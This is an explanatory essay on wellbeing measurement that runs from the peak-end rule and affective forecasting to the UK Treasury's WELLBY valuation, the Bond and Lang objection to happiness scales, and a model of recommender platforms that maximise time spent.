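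The peak-end rule is less accurate outside short, unpleasant experiences. In *From Experience to Memory*, Strijbosch, Mitas and colleagues (2019) showed 40 students a virtual reality film that begins with a scientific triumph and ends with a scientist about to delete the viewer's mind. Average feelings predicted the students' overall verdicts better than peaks and endings did. The paper also describes research on holidays in which peaks and endings predicted people's memories after three weeks but not after seven. Surveys in three countries found that people largely ignored the ending when judging a whole day, according to *End-of-visit experience and patient trust in traditional Chinese medicine outpatient care*.

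An attempt to extend the peak-end rule to gifts did not hold up in a later study. In 2008, Do, Rupert and Wolford reported that children who received a chocolate bar followed by bubblegum were less pleased than children who received only the chocolate. Mah and Bernstein (2019), in *No Peak-End Rule for Simple Positive Experiences Observed in Children and Adults*, tried similar gifts on 988 people aged 2 to 97. In their first experiment, people rated a Mars bar 5.72 out of 7 and a Mars bar followed by a lollipop 5.76. This counts against applying the rule to gifts, but receiving two sweets takes so little time that it hardly tests whether people neglect the duration of an experience.

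In *If you were happy and you know it, clap your hands!*, Scharbert, Utesch and colleagues (2025) analysed 131,575 reports from 1,889 people going about their daily lives. Peaks and endings had a disproportionate influence on how people later judged the period, but the size of the effect depended on how the researchers phrased the question. Ariely and Loewenstein (2000) argued that people asked to rate a past experience often assume the researcher wants an average, which makes it reasonable to ignore duration. This can't fully explain the cold-water result, because those students were choosing which experience to repeat.

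### Predicting how an event will feel

People also have to choose between things they have never tried, so they have to predict how each will make them feel. They make some of these predictions well. Gilbert, Pinel and colleagues (1998) point out in *Immune Neglect* that most people know they would enjoy a weekend in Paris more than gallbladder surgery. People are worse at predicting how long a feeling will last.

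One of the six studies in *Immune Neglect* concerned tenure, a permanent academic post that a university either grants or refuses after several years. Assistant professors at the University of Texas at Austin predicted how happy they would be in the years after the decision. The researchers compared these predictions with the happiness of former assistant professors who had already been granted or refused tenure. Those who had been refused were happier than the assistant professors expected to be if refused. Similarly, people who had never been through a break-up expected to be less happy two months after one than recently separated people were.

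Both studies compared different people, so part of the gap could come from differences in who had been refused tenure or left by a partner, or in who agreed to answer. Other studies in the series followed the same people over time and found that they also overestimated how long a bad feeling would last.

Gilbert and colleagues suggest six causes. One is focalism, or concentrating on a single event and forgetting what else will be going on. Wilson and Gilbert (2005) give the example of football fans who imagine their team winning and don't think about the deadlines, car repairs and visitors that will also affect their mood that week. Another is immune neglect. People get over bad news partly by explaining it away, for instance by deciding they never much liked the job, but they don't foresee doing this. Focalism can exaggerate predictions of both joy and misery, but immune neglect should exaggerate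 only predictions of misery, because people have little reason to explain good news away.

The Happier Lives Institute's *Affective forecasting* (2025) lists projection bias as a common error, in which people exaggerate how much their future tastes will resemble their present ones. For example, someone who shops for the week while hungry is likely to buy too much.

These errors matter to anyone who treats purchases as evidence of benefit. If buyers overestimate how much pleasure a new car will give them and for how long, what they pay reflects the pleasure they predicted. Wilson and Gilbert observe that these buyers might be better off spending the money on something else.

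### The dispute over the questions

Levine, Lench and colleagues (2012), in *Accuracy and Artifact*, argued that researchers had produced part of the error in people's predictions. In a typical study, people imagine an event, such as their candidate winning an election, and predict how happy they will feel "in general". After the event, the researchers ask how happy they are in general, without mentioning the election. People who have just imagined the election may think the first question is about their reaction to it, in which case their prediction and their later report answer different questions.

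To test this, Levine and colleagues questioned 394 students who clearly preferred either Barack Obama or John McCain, three weeks before the 2008 presidential election and again in the days after it. Some students predicted and later reported their happiness about the result, and others their happiness in general. The students accurately predicted their feelings about the result. They overestimated only when they predicted their general happiness and later reported it with no mention of the election. In further studies, most people misread the general question in the way the researchers suspected, and a clearer version reduced the overestimate.

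Wilson and Gilbert replied in *The impact bias is alive and well* (2013). "Impact bias" is their name for overestimating how much an event will affect one's feelings. They objected mainly to the part of the article that pooled earlier research, which they said left out many contrary studies and misclassified others. Levine and colleagues responded in *Like Schrödinger's Cat, the Impact Bias Is Both Dead and Alive* that they found the same pattern after excluding and reclassifying studies as their critics recommended.

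The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. Levine and colleagues accept that people overestimate how much events affect their general mood, and they did not test predictions of how long feelings last. General mood matters more for happiness over time. A man may correctly predict how pleased he will be whenever he thinks about his new house, but misjudge how often he will think about it.

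### Choosing something other than happiness

The people described so far chose against their own happiness by mistake, but people can also do so knowingly. In *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier?*, Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues (2012) asked 2,699 people which of two options they would pick and which one they expected to leave them happier. One hypothetical choice was between a job paying $80,000 a year that allowed seven and a half hours' sleep a night and a job paying $140,000 with unusual hours that allowed only six.

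The two answers matched 83% of the time. When they differed, they tended to differ in the same direction. In the job question, for example, more people said they would choose the higher salary than said it would make them happier. People's expectations about their sense of purpose, control over their lives, family's happiness and social status helped explain what they would choose, even after the researchers accounted for predicted happiness.

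Bad predictions can't explain these mismatches, because the researchers compared each person's choice with that person's own prediction. Suppose a woman takes the $140,000 job because she wrongly believes it will make her happier. She is part of the 83% whose answers match. Her colleague expects to be less happy in that job but takes it to pay for his children's education. His answers don't match, even though he has made no mistake about his feelings. Better information about how tired, well-paid people feel might change her mind, but probably not his.

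The 83% therefore doesn't show how often people choose what will actually make them happiest. Not every mismatch is a considered decision either, since people may expect to give in to a temptation they would rather resist. The choices were also imaginary, and people may weigh sleep against money differently when the job offer is real. Even so, the study makes it hard to believe that people aim only at happiness. A hedonist can reply that the father is wrong about what is good for him, or that he is giving up some of his own wellbeing for his children's. On most desire theories, a system that steered him towards the happier job could make his life worse.

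### Wanting without liking

Kent Berridge's research suggests that people can also choose things that don't make them happier without mispredicting their feelings or pursuing some other goal. Berridge separates liking, the pleasure something gives, from wanting, the pull it has on a person or animal. Wanting in this sense is not a judgement that the thing is worth having. A cue such as the smell of a cigarette can trigger it in someone who has firmly decided to stop smoking.

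Most of the evidence comes from rats and mice. Rats lick their lips when they taste sugar and gape when they taste something bitter, much as human babies do, and Berridge uses these reactions to measure liking. He and Terry Robinson destroyed almost all the dopamine, a chemical messenger, in the parts of rats' brains that deal with reward. The rats stopped seeking food and would have starved without tube feeding, but they still licked their lips normally when sugar reached their tongues. Mice with unusually high dopamine ran faster towards a sweet reward but showed no more signs of enjoying it.

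In *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, Robinson and Berridge (2013) trained rats to expect a squirt of disgustingly salty water whenever a certain lever appeared, until the rats backed away from the lever. They then gave the rats drugs that made their bodies crave salt. The next time the lever appeared, the rats rushed over and nibbled it, before they had tasted salt in their new state. The rats had no memory of enjoying the salty water, so a prediction based on past pleasure can't have drawn them to the lever.

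Facial expressions are imperfect evidence of pleasure. A rat whose brainstem has been cut off from the rest of its brain still makes them, so they may not prove that the animal feels anything. But in intact rats, the expressions change much as human reports of pleasure do. A rat licks its lips more at sugar when it is hungry, and a rat short of salt starts licking its lips at salty water it used to reject.

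The human evidence is less direct. Some patients with Parkinson's disease begin to gamble or shop compulsively when they take drugs that imitate dopamine, and often stop when doctors reduce the dose. This fits Berridge's account, although it doesn't rule out that the drugs also make gambling more enjoyable. If the drugs increase only wanting, an economist who inferred a patient's preferences from his betting would wrongly conclude that the drug had given him a new source of benefit.

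## Life satisfaction scores as a target for government

A government could ask people how satisfied they are with their lives, work out which circumstances raise or lower their answers, and use the results to choose between policies, instead of relying on people's predictions of what will benefit them. The UK government has a standard method for doing this, which includes a price in pounds for one point of life satisfaction.

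### What a WELLBY is worth

British officials who propose significant public spending must compare their options using HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2026), the finance ministry's manual. They express costs and benefits in pounds where they can. This is easy for concrete and wages, which have market prices, but harder for a quiet street or a cure for loneliness. Officials can estimate a price for these from revealed preferences, such as how much more people pay for houses near a park, or ask people what they would pay. They can also use wellbeing valuation, in which researchers estimate how much something changes people's life satisfaction and officials convert that change into money.

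The unit is the WELLBY, or wellbeing-adjusted life year. One WELLBY is a change of one point in life satisfaction, on a scale from 0 to 10, for one person for one year:

WELLBYs = people × change in points × years

Suppose a programme raises the life satisfaction of 1,000 people by 0.2 points for two years. That is 1,000 × 0.2 × 2 = 400 WELLBYs. HM Treasury's *Wellbeing Guidance for Appraisal* (2021) gives a standard value of £13,000 per WELLBY, so the gain is worth £5.2 million. Its low and high values of £10,000 and £16,000 would make the gain worth £4 million or £6.4 million. Officials would then discount the second year's gain slightly, as they do with other future benefits.

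The standard value was still £13,000 in mid-2026. The current *Green Book*, in force since February, refers officials to the separate wellbeing guidance for the figure. Hansard's *Parliamentary Debates* (2026) records that on 23 June an MP asked the Chancellor, Rachel Reeves, whether she planned to update that guidance. Reeves cited the 2021 edition and announced no new one.

The £13,000 is in 2019 prices, so officials have to bring it up to date:

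value now = £13,000 × (prices now ÷ prices in 2019) × (real GDP per person now ÷ real GDP per person in 2019)^1.3

The last term is there because an extra pound matters less to people as they get richer, so it takes more pounds to match the same gain in satisfaction. If prices had risen by 25% since 2019 and real GDP per person by 1%, a WELLBY would now be worth about £16,460.

When wellbeing is the only outcome that matters, officials can skip the conversion and compare what each option costs per WELLBY. In an invented example from the Treasury, eight weeks of support for patients costs £2,000 a person, or about £3,200 per WELLBY, while twelve weeks of group support costs £550 a person, or £1,000 per WELLBY. In *Using WELLBYs to demonstrate the social value of social prescribing*, Dayson, Wilson, Leather and colleagues (2026) used the unit to value a real English scheme that connected people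 with poor mental health to nature-based activities.

### How the Treasury arrived at £13,000

The Treasury took the midpoint of two estimates. The lower one starts from the £70,158 (in 2019 prices) at which the government already values a quality-adjusted life year (QALY), which is a year in full health. People with no health problems rate their lives about 8 out of 10 on average. To convert QALYs into WELLBYs, the Treasury also needed the score at which a person would be indifferent between living and dying. In a small British survey, this score was about 2. The Treasury thought this was too high, because far more people report a score of 2 or below than take their own lives, so it assumed a score of 1. The difference between 8 and 1 makes one QALY equal to seven WELLBYs, so a WELLBY is worth £70,158 ÷ 7 = £10,023.

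The choice of 1 is a judgement based on little evidence, because people who find life not worth living may have other reasons to stay alive. Using 2 would have given £11,693.

The higher estimate comes from research on income. According to the figures the Treasury used, a 1% rise in income raises life satisfaction by about 0.0196 points. In 2019, 1% of average earnings (£30,673) was about £307, so a full point is worth £307 ÷ 0.0196, or roughly £15,650, which the Treasury rounded to £16,000.

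The research measured satisfaction from 1 to 7, and the Treasury converted the result to the 0 to 10 scale by multiplying by 11/7, the ratio of the number of possible answers. It could equally have used the ratio of the number of steps between answers, 10/6, which would give about £14,700.

In a background paper, HM Treasury explains that it wanted a value that was easy to apply and consistent with both the values the government already used and the research on income. The resulting figure of £13,000 is a reasonable convention rather than a measurement. The lower estimate also depends on stated preferences, because the price of a QALY comes from surveys of what people would pay to reduce risks to their lives. Officials use wellbeing valuation partly to avoid relying on such answers.

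The same value applies to everybody. A rich person would pay more than a poor person for the same improvement, so a value that varied with income would direct spending towards the rich. The Treasury rejected this as unfair.

### What floods cost, by two methods

A study for the water company Anglian Water matched official survey answers with flood records to compare the life satisfaction of customers whose homes had flooded with that of customers whose homes had not. HM Treasury sets the results, converted to money at £13,000 per WELLBY, beside values from surveys that asked people what they would pay to reduce the risk of a flood.

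| Type of flood | Value per property from life satisfaction | Value per property from stated preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Water inside the property | £42,172 | £32,869 |
| Sewage inside the property | £145,220 | £101,500 |
| Sewage outside the property | £16,375 | £7,200 |

Both methods rank the floods in the same order, but the values from life satisfaction are 28% to 127% higher than those from stated preferences. One explanation is that people who have never had sewage in their kitchen underestimate how bad it is. If so, a government that relied on stated preferences would spend too little on preventing floods.

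But the gap could have other causes. The surveys concerned a hypothetical change in risk, while the satisfaction figures came from people whose homes had actually flooded. The floods also didn't affect households at random, and the researchers conceded that something else about the flooded households might explain part of their lower satisfaction.

### Whether a 7 always means the same

Officials who add up WELLBYs have to assume that a rise from 3 to 4 is worth as much as a rise from 7 to 8, and that a one-point rise is worth the same whoever reports it. On these assumptions, raising 1,000 people from 7 to 7.2 does as much good as raising 200 people from 2 to 3.

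People may use the scale differently. A woman who thinks nothing is perfect may never answer 10, while her equally contented neighbour gives a 10 every year. Researchers can deal with this by comparing each person's answers over time. That comparison doesn't help if one person spreads her answers from 0 to 10 and another keeps his between 5 and 8, because the same improvement will move her score further than his.

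People may also change how they use the scale. Suppose a man loses the use of his legs and answers 4 in the first month and 7 three years later. He may have become more satisfied, or he may now be comparing himself with other disabled people and mean something different by 7. His answers alone don't show which. Similarly, a country's average could stay flat for decades while people's lives improved, if their standards rose as fast as their circumstances.

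But scores do not always return to where they started. The Treasury cites evidence that people who lose their jobs report lower wellbeing for as long as they are out of work, and that people do not get used to noise. Both findings would be surprising if people simply reset the scale to fit their circumstances.

The wording and order of questions can also affect the answers. The US General Social Survey has asked Americans since 1972 how happy they are. In every year but the first, this question came straight after one about the respondent's marriage. Someone who has just been thinking about a bad marriage may give a gloomier answer about life in general. The British Household Panel Survey changed its wording in 2001 and replaced its numbered boxes with faces. Most researchers consider the change too small to matter, but others leave that year out.

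The OECD's 2025 guidelines recommend putting questions on wellbeing near the start of a survey, and never straight after questions about income, politics, discrimination or anything else likely to stir strong feelings. People give higher scores by phone than in person, and usually lower scores online, though the online difference may be small. The OECD therefore asks statistics offices to publish the method they used. It also asks them to test any new wording on part of the sample before switching. It recommends at least 2,000 respondents, and ideally 5,000 or more, and says nobody should answer for someone else in their household.

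The OECD also advises reporting the distribution of scores along with the average. Its guidelines have three core questions, which cover life satisfaction, whether the things one does are worthwhile and, for the first time, pain. The OECD treats these as only part of wellbeing, to be read alongside measures of income, health, safety and the environment.

### Income, satisfaction and daily feeling

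UK statisticians also ask people how happy and how anxious they felt yesterday, but the Treasury has no standard monetary value for a change in those answers. It acknowledges that a trip to the cinema can make people happier without affecting their life satisfaction. A policy that made people's days slightly more pleasant but didn't change how they rated their lives overall would therefore produce no WELLBYs.

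People's ratings of their lives and their daily feelings can diverge as income rises, so the measured benefit of income depends on which of them a survey asks about. In *High income improves evaluation of life but not emotional well-being* (2010), Kahneman and the economist Angus Deaton analysed more than 450,000 answers to a daily survey of Americans. People rated their lives on a ladder from the worst possible life to the best, and said whether they had felt emotions such as enjoyment, stress and sadness during much of the previous day. Ratings on the ladder kept rising with income, but daily feelings improved only up to an income of about $75,000 a year.

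The psychologist Matthew Killingsworth found no such limit in *Experienced well-being rises with income, even above $75,000 per year* (2021). He used a phone app to ask 33,391 working Americans at random moments how they felt, on a continuous scale from very bad to very good. Their reported feelings kept improving with income well above $75,000.

Killingsworth and Kahneman then worked together to explain the conflict, with the psychologist Barbara Mellers as mediator. In *Income and emotional well-being: A conflict resolved* (2023), they found both patterns in Killingsworth's data. Among the unhappiest 15% to 20% of people, feelings improved with income up to about $100,000 and then levelled off. Among happier people, feelings kept improving as income rose. The 2010 study had used yes-or-no questions, which are good at detecting misery but can't distinguish fairly happy people from very happy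 ones, so it had mostly recorded the pattern among the unhappy.

Much of the apparent gap between satisfaction and feeling therefore came from how the researchers had asked about feeling. The studies also compare richer people with poorer people, which doesn't show how much happier a pay rise would make anyone. The Treasury's higher estimate of the price of a WELLBY depends on how strongly income affects satisfaction. If the true effect were half as large, the same calculation would give about £31,300.

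### Bond and Lang's objection

In *The sad truth about happiness scales*, the economists Timothy Bond and Kevin Lang (2019) argue that surveys can hardly ever show which of two groups is happier on average. For example, suppose people can answer 1 (not too happy), 2 (pretty happy) or 3 (very happy). Everybody in group A answers 2, while half of group B answers 1 and the other half answers 3.

| Happiness that the answers 1, 2 and 3 stand for | Average of group A | Average of group B | Happier group |
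|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 2 | 2 | Neither |
| 1, 2, 4 | 2 | **2.5** | B |
| 0, 2, 3 | **2** | 1.5 | A |

The groups tie if the steps are equal. B is happier if the step from "pretty happy" to "very happy" is twice as large as the step below it, and A is happier if it is half as large. The survey records only the order of the answers, which is the same in all three cases.

In real surveys, people who choose the same broad answer may also differ in how happy they are, as Bond points out in an article from Purdue University (2019). Researchers could rank two groups without any assumption about these hidden differences only if nobody in the happier group chose the lowest answer and nobody in the other group chose the highest. Bond and Lang found no such case in the data they examined.

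Researchers usually get round this by assuming that happiness follows a bell curve in each group. But if that is true of happiness measured as h, it is possible to measure it instead as e^(ch), where c is any positive number. Everybody stays in the same order, but differences at the top of the scale become larger. A group with mean μ and standard deviation σ now has the average

e^(cμ + c²σ²/2)

Stretching the top of the scale makes a wide spread raise a group's average. Suppose group A has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, and group B has a mean of 0.9 and a standard deviation of 1.2. A is ahead on the original scale, but with c = 1, A's average becomes 4.48 and B's becomes 5.05, which puts B ahead. Stretching the bottom of the scale instead makes a wide spread lower the average. Whenever two groups differ in spread, one of these stretches will reverse their order.

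In the empirical appendix (2018), Bond and Lang used such stretches to reverse nine well-known findings, including results on marriage, children, disability and unemployment. One was the Easterlin paradox, the finding that richer people within a country tend to be happier but the country does not become happier as it grows richer. In the US data, if happiness is assumed to follow a bell curve, its average falls slightly as national income rises, and its spread narrows. If misery is given enough weight, the narrower spread outweighs the lower average, and Americans have become happier. The paradox disappears at a stretch of c = 0.68, but the rise in happiness is statistically significant at the 5% level only with a stretch more than three times as strong.

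Where a survey offered at least four answers, Bond and Lang could also test the assumption that different groups used those answers in the same way. They rejected it in every case they tested, although the test assumes that happiness follows a bell curve or a stretched version of one.

### Replies to Bond and Lang

The mathematics is correct, so the disagreement is about which scales are plausible. In the Easterlin example, c = 0.68 means that a fall in happiness counts about twice as much as an equal fall that starts one band higher, where a band is the whole range that people call "pretty happy". This is a substantive claim about happiness. It isn't absurd, but someone who thinks the steps are roughly equal can reasonably reject it.

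There are some reasons to think that life satisfaction scores are comparable. The OECD recommends numbered scales from 0 to 10 partly because people are more likely to treat the steps between numbers as equal than the steps between verbal answers such as "pretty happy". In work for the Happier Lives Institute, Michael Plant defends the comparability of such scales by arguing that people answering a vague question want to be understood, so they look for the interpretation that others are most likely to share. He thinks the obvious one is that 0 and 10 are the lowest and highest levels that people realistically reach, with equal steps between. This is a plausible account of how people might come to use the scale in the same way, but it doesn't show that they do.

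In *The scientific value of numerical measures of human feelings* (2022), the economists Caspar Kaiser and Andrew Oswald followed tens of thousands of people in three countries over four decades. A single number for how someone felt predicted their later behaviour better than a combined set of social and economic facts about them. People who gave lower scores to their job, partner or neighbourhood were more likely to leave, and each point lower on the scale went with a similar increase in that likelihood.

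If the steps between scores were very unequal, this line would be nearly straight only by coincidence, because the effect of dissatisfaction on leaving would have to be uneven in just the way that cancelled them out. The same coincidence would have to occur for jobs, relationships and homes. The result is therefore good evidence against very unequal steps, but weaker evidence against slightly unequal ones. It also doesn't settle whether two groups with the same average score are equally satisfied.

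In *Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being*, Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues (2023) tried to measure directly how people differ in their use of rating scales. They asked about 3,350 people questions that should have the same answer for everyone, such as how dark a shape on the screen was. Somebody who rates every shape unusually high probably rates her life unusually high too, and researchers can adjust for that. People differed substantially in how they used the scale, and the adjustment changed some standard results about wellbeing but not others. The method can only correct habits that carry over from rating shapes to rating lives, and some may not, since a person might rate shades of grey strictly but his own success generously.

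Randomised trials avoid part of the problem. If officials assign places on a programme by lottery, generous and strict scorers should be equally common in both groups. The Treasury prefers this kind of evidence but says few such trials have measured wellbeing. The programme can still change how people use the scale, and a lottery doesn't show whether a rise from 2 to 3 matters more than one from 7 to 8.

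That last question is partly about priorities rather than measurement. A minister who cares most about people in misery could prefer group A to group B even if she knew the steps were equal. Bond and Lang accept that a choice of scale can express this kind of priority. In that case, more accurate surveys would not settle the question.

### Rewarding officials for a higher score

In the UK, life satisfaction informs decisions but doesn't determine them. HM Treasury tells officials not to judge value for money by any single measure, and to consider benefits they can't price. A government that took the score more seriously might pay local officials according to the average life satisfaction in their area.

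If officials were paid to raise the average life satisfaction score, the easiest way to do it would be to change the survey. They could switch from online forms to phone interviews, or ask about life satisfaction straight after a question about close friends, and the average would probably rise without anybody's life improving. An independent statistics office with a fixed questionnaire could prevent this.

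Officials could also change who answers, which would be harder to prevent. The UK's main wellbeing survey leaves out people in care homes and prisons, so moving unhappy people into either would raise the average. So would building expensive flats for contented newcomers while poorer tenants moved away. The average also covers only living people, so saving the life of somebody less satisfied than average lowers it. A count of WELLBYs avoids this last flaw if it includes the years of life people gain.

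Officials could also try to keep people's expectations low. An official whose bonus depended on life satisfaction scores would have a reason to cancel a programme like the one that reached Nussbaum's malnourished women if the women's anger at their condition lowered their scores more than the programme's benefits raised them.

Even honest officials would neglect benefits that barely affect the score. According to HM Treasury, a small improvement in road safety is unlikely to show up in life satisfaction, because hardly anyone notices a slightly lower chance of a crash. An official who moved money from making junctions safer to street festivals might raise satisfaction while more people died on the roads. Life satisfaction is also a poor measure of the value people place on things they never use, such as a forest they want to leave to the next generation.

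Medical Xpress (2019) reports that Lang would rather governments looked beyond GDP to indicators such as suicide, illness, length of life and environmental damage. In the same article, Bond calls a single summary score "really seductive" but says it is usually not the best policy. A set of several indicators would at least include road deaths and damaged forests. Somebody would still have to decide how many points of satisfaction a road death outweighs, and an official whose bonus depended on the answer would have a conflict of interest.

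Elected politicians may already have a milder version of this incentive. Hansard records Peter Lamb, the MP who questioned Reeves, telling the Commons that wellbeing had predicted election results across Europe better than traditional economic measures. If he is right, governments gain votes when people become more satisfied. But voters respond to their own lives rather than the published average, so a government can't win them over by rearranging the questionnaire.

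## A model of a well-meaning platform that maximises time spent

Officials who use life satisfaction scores at least ask people how they are, while companies that run video and social media sites mostly watch what people do. These companies record engagement, meaning clicks, replies, shares and time spent, and use it to decide what to show next. According to *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (2022), most recommender systems aim mainly at some form of engagement, though they also use other signals.

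*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) models a platform that aims only to benefit its users but can observe only their behaviour, and examines when it would still serve them badly. More time on a site usually means more advertising income, but the model excludes greed as an explanation for any harm.

They begin with a guest at a party who sits down beside a bowl of crisps and eats nearly all of them before he notices. The host could conclude that he loves crisps and refill the bowl. The guest might be delighted, or he might be hoping that somebody will move the bowl out of reach, and the host cannot tell which from the nearly empty bowl.

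### Two selves and four quantities

The model divides each user into an impulsive self, which reacts to whatever is on the screen, and a reflective self, which looks ahead. If an item appeals to the impulsive self, the user goes on to the next one without considering whether to leave. If it doesn't, the reflective self decides whether to stay. It also decides whether to visit at all, knowing how visits usually turn out.

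Four quantities determine what happens:

- v is the average value of an item to the reflective self while it still wants more.
- W is the value of whatever the user would otherwise do in the time an item takes.
- q is the chance, after each item, that the reflective self still wants more.
- p is the chance that an item appeals to the impulsive self, so that the user carries on automatically. Kleinberg and colleagues call this "moreishness".

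Once the reflective self has had enough, further items are worth nothing to it but still take up time. A visit therefore has two stages, before and after this point. After each item in the first stage, the user remains in that stage with probability q. The expected number of items in the first stage, N, therefore satisfies N = 1 + qN, so N = 1/(1 − q). Each of these items gains her v − W on average.

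In the second stage, only the impulsive self keeps her there. With probability p she watches another item and then faces the same chance again. If M is the expected number of these extra items, M = p(1 + M), so M = p/(1 − p). Each one costs her W. Adding the two stages gives:

expected benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

expected session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

If the expected benefit is negative, the reflective self stays away and both quantities are zero. The table uses v = 1.5 and W = 1, so a benefit of 1 equals the value of the time she gives up to watch one item.

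| q | p | Expected items per visit | Expected benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 2.5 |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 6 | 1.5 |
| 0.8 | 0.7 | 7.3 | 0.17 |
| 0.8 | 0.72 | 0 (she stays away) | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | **11** | **4** |

With q at 0.8, making the feed more moreish lengthens her visits and steadily reduces what she gets from them. Visits reach their maximum length, about 7.5 items, when p is just over 0.71. At that point a visit is worth nothing to her, and if p rises any further she quits. Kleinberg and colleagues prove the general result that if only p changes, the feed that maximises time spent gives the user no benefit.

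Suppose the platform starts with p at 0.5 and raises q from 0.8 to 0.9 by finding items that hold the reflective self's interest for longer. Her visits grow from 6 items to 11, and her benefit rises from 1.5 to 4. Raising p to 0.7 instead would also have lengthened her visits, but her benefit would have fallen to 0.17. A platform that measures only the length of her visits would count either change as an improvement.

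### Why the direction of change matters

A platform selects videos by features it can observe, such as topic or length, and cannot set p, q and v directly. Each selection has its own combination of the three. Kleinberg and colleagues call the set of available combinations the content manifold. Whether time spent is a good proxy for benefit depends on what this set contains and which way the platform moves through it.

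An earlier version of the paper compares celebrity gossip with educational science videos. If gossip is mostly moreish and science mostly valuable, a platform that maximises viewing time will harm its users when it shows gossip and benefit them when it shows science. The comparison is only an illustration, because the same video can tempt one person and be useful to another.

The qualities often come together, because a funnier video is both better and harder to stop watching. Suppose that v = 1.5 + p, while q stays at 0.8 and W at 1. Making the feed harder to stop watching now helps the user at first. Her benefit climbs from 2.5 at p = 0 to about 4 at p = 0.55, then falls to zero at about p = 0.87. Her visits lengthen throughout, from 5 items to nearly 12. A platform that stopped at p = 0.55 would serve her well, but it couldn't identify that point from the length of her visits.

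Time spent can also be a misleading measure when the impulsive self plays no part. Someone who wants to pair her earphones with her phone would be happiest with one clear video. If that video is worth 3 to her and she then leaves, her net benefit is 2. If the platform instead offers vaguer videos worth 1.2 each and she needs five of them on average, she stays five times as long but her net benefit is only 1.

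In the model, time spent can fail as a proxy for benefit in only two ways. Whenever the feed that maximises time differs from the one that maximises benefit, and each is strictly better on its own measure, the time-maximising feed is either more moreish or holds people for longer with less valuable items. If nothing on offer is very moreish and everything is about equally valuable, maximising time spent comes close to maximising benefit.

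Kleinberg and colleagues also extend the model to sites that show several thumbnails and let the user pick. More choice helps the reflective self find something good, but it also makes the impulsive self more likely to find something irresistible. If each thumbnail has a 10% chance of being irresistible, a page of ten has a 65% chance of containing at least one that is. A platform that maximises time spent tends to offer more choices than is best for the user, though there are exceptions.

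### Telling a better feed from a more compulsive one

The most direct solution is to survey users. Surveys produce far less data than recorded behaviour, but a platform could test several changes to its feed, survey a sample of users after each, and see whether the changes that lengthened visits also left people more satisfied. It could also ask users how long they had meant to stay. In the model, the gap between the intended and actual length is p/(1 − p), so the platform could calculate p from it. Shrinking that gap would be a poor target in itself, because someone who never visits has no unwanted time.

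A platform might instead check whether people are less satisfied after long sessions than after short ones. If p is higher than q, benefit eventually falls as sessions get longer. But this check can miss a bad feed. When q is 0.8 and p is 0.7, the average visit is hardly worth making, yet the very longest sessions are among the most worthwhile, because a user who stays that long probably wanted to.

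Return visits are more informative than session length because the reflective self decides whether to come back. Suppose a second user has better things to do, so her W is 1.1. She gains 0.9 from a visit when p is 0.5 but would lose about 0.57 when p is 0.7. At the higher p she stops coming, while the first user stays longer than before. Longer visits from fewer people are therefore a warning sign. A heavy user suddenly deleting her account is another, but it comes after her visits have been nearly worthless to her for some time.

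Platforms can also learn from reminders to take a break. If many people leave as soon as a reminder appears, the impulsive self was probably keeping them there. In the model, mixing different kinds of item averages their values of p, q and v, so we can calculate the effect of breaks. Suppose one item in ten is a break that takes as long as a video, is worth nothing, tempts nobody and leaves the user's appetite for more unchanged. At p = 0.72, this raises the benefit of a visit to 0.10, just enough to bring back the user who had quit. At p = 0.5, it cuts her benefit from 1.5 to about 1.13, because she mostly wanted to watch and the breaks waste her time.

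*The Inversion Problem* (Kleinberg et al., 2023), which the three researchers wrote with the economist Jens Ludwig, recommends comparing behaviour that takes little thought, such as clicking, with behaviour that takes more, such as reading an article to the end. Where the two differ, the platform should trust clicks less. A small survey could then show how much weight to give each signal, and the platform could apply those weights to all users. The paper concedes that this would reduce the bias in the evidence but not remove it.

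### What the model leaves out

Because the reflective self knows what to expect, the platform can reduce the average benefit of a visit to zero but never below it. Real people are worse at predicting their own experience. Suppose a user believes p is 0.5 when it is 0.8. She expects to gain 1.5 from each visit but loses 1.5. She may learn from this, but until she does, the platform makes her worse off than if it didn't exist. A link from a friend can have the same effect, because it brings her to the site before her reflective self has decided whether to visit.

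Kleinberg and colleagues also assume that users don't change. They distinguish moreishness from addiction, in which past use changes how later use, or going without, feels. In their model, staying too long yesterday doesn't make a user more likely to do so today. Habits could make the problem worse, because a platform change that looks harmless over a week might build a habit that lasts for years.

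The researchers did not estimate p or q for any real platform. They prove that good intentions aren't enough, but finding out how often time spent and benefit diverge requires studies of real feeds, such as the one comparing Twitter's ranking with what its users said they wanted.

### Which self should count?

The analysis above measures benefit from the reflective self's point of view. Kleinberg and colleagues explicitly treat that self's preferences as the person's "actual" ones. This is a judgement about wellbeing, and much of the analysis depends on it.

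The model assigns zero value to the extra items in the second stage, however enjoyable they are. Suppose each gives the user pleasure worth 0.8. With q at 0.8 and p at 0.7, each extra item then leaves her only 0.2 worse off, and the benefit of a visit is about 2 instead of 0.17. If the pleasure were worth more than 1, the longer visit would be better for her. A hedonist would therefore need to know how the extra videos feel. If they attract her without giving pleasure, like the lever that Berridge's rats nibbled, zero is about right.

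The reflective self can also be wrong. *The Inversion Problem* acknowledges that automatic choices are sometimes better than deliberate ones, especially in familiar situations where people have had plenty of practice. It defines preferences as what people would choose if they deliberated more, but adds that it can't hope to measure "true preferences (whatever that may even mean)". People may also plan an improving evening because they think they ought to want one. In *Recommendation and Temptation*, Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2024) mention that one of them ordered *Lawrence of Arabia* as a first Netflix DVD and returned it unwatched four months later. Temptation may have kept getting in the way of a film that person really wanted to see, or they may mainly have liked the idea of being someone who watches it.

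There is still good reason to give the reflective self more authority, because it compares the next video with sleep, work or a phone call, while the impulsive self considers only the video. On Parfit's view that global desires determine wellbeing, there is a further reason, since only the reflective self has desires about life as a whole.

Anwar and colleagues suggest letting users choose at the outset between a feed that maximises engagement and one that helps them resist temptation. They predict that users would always choose the second, because their reflective selves would be choosing. That may be true, but the result would then depend mostly on when the platform asks. Someone who picks the second feed at breakfast might switch to the first at eleven at night, and the model gives no basis for deciding which choice to respect. A choice that the user is happy with in both moods is much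 better evidence of which feed to give her.

### Recommending against temptation

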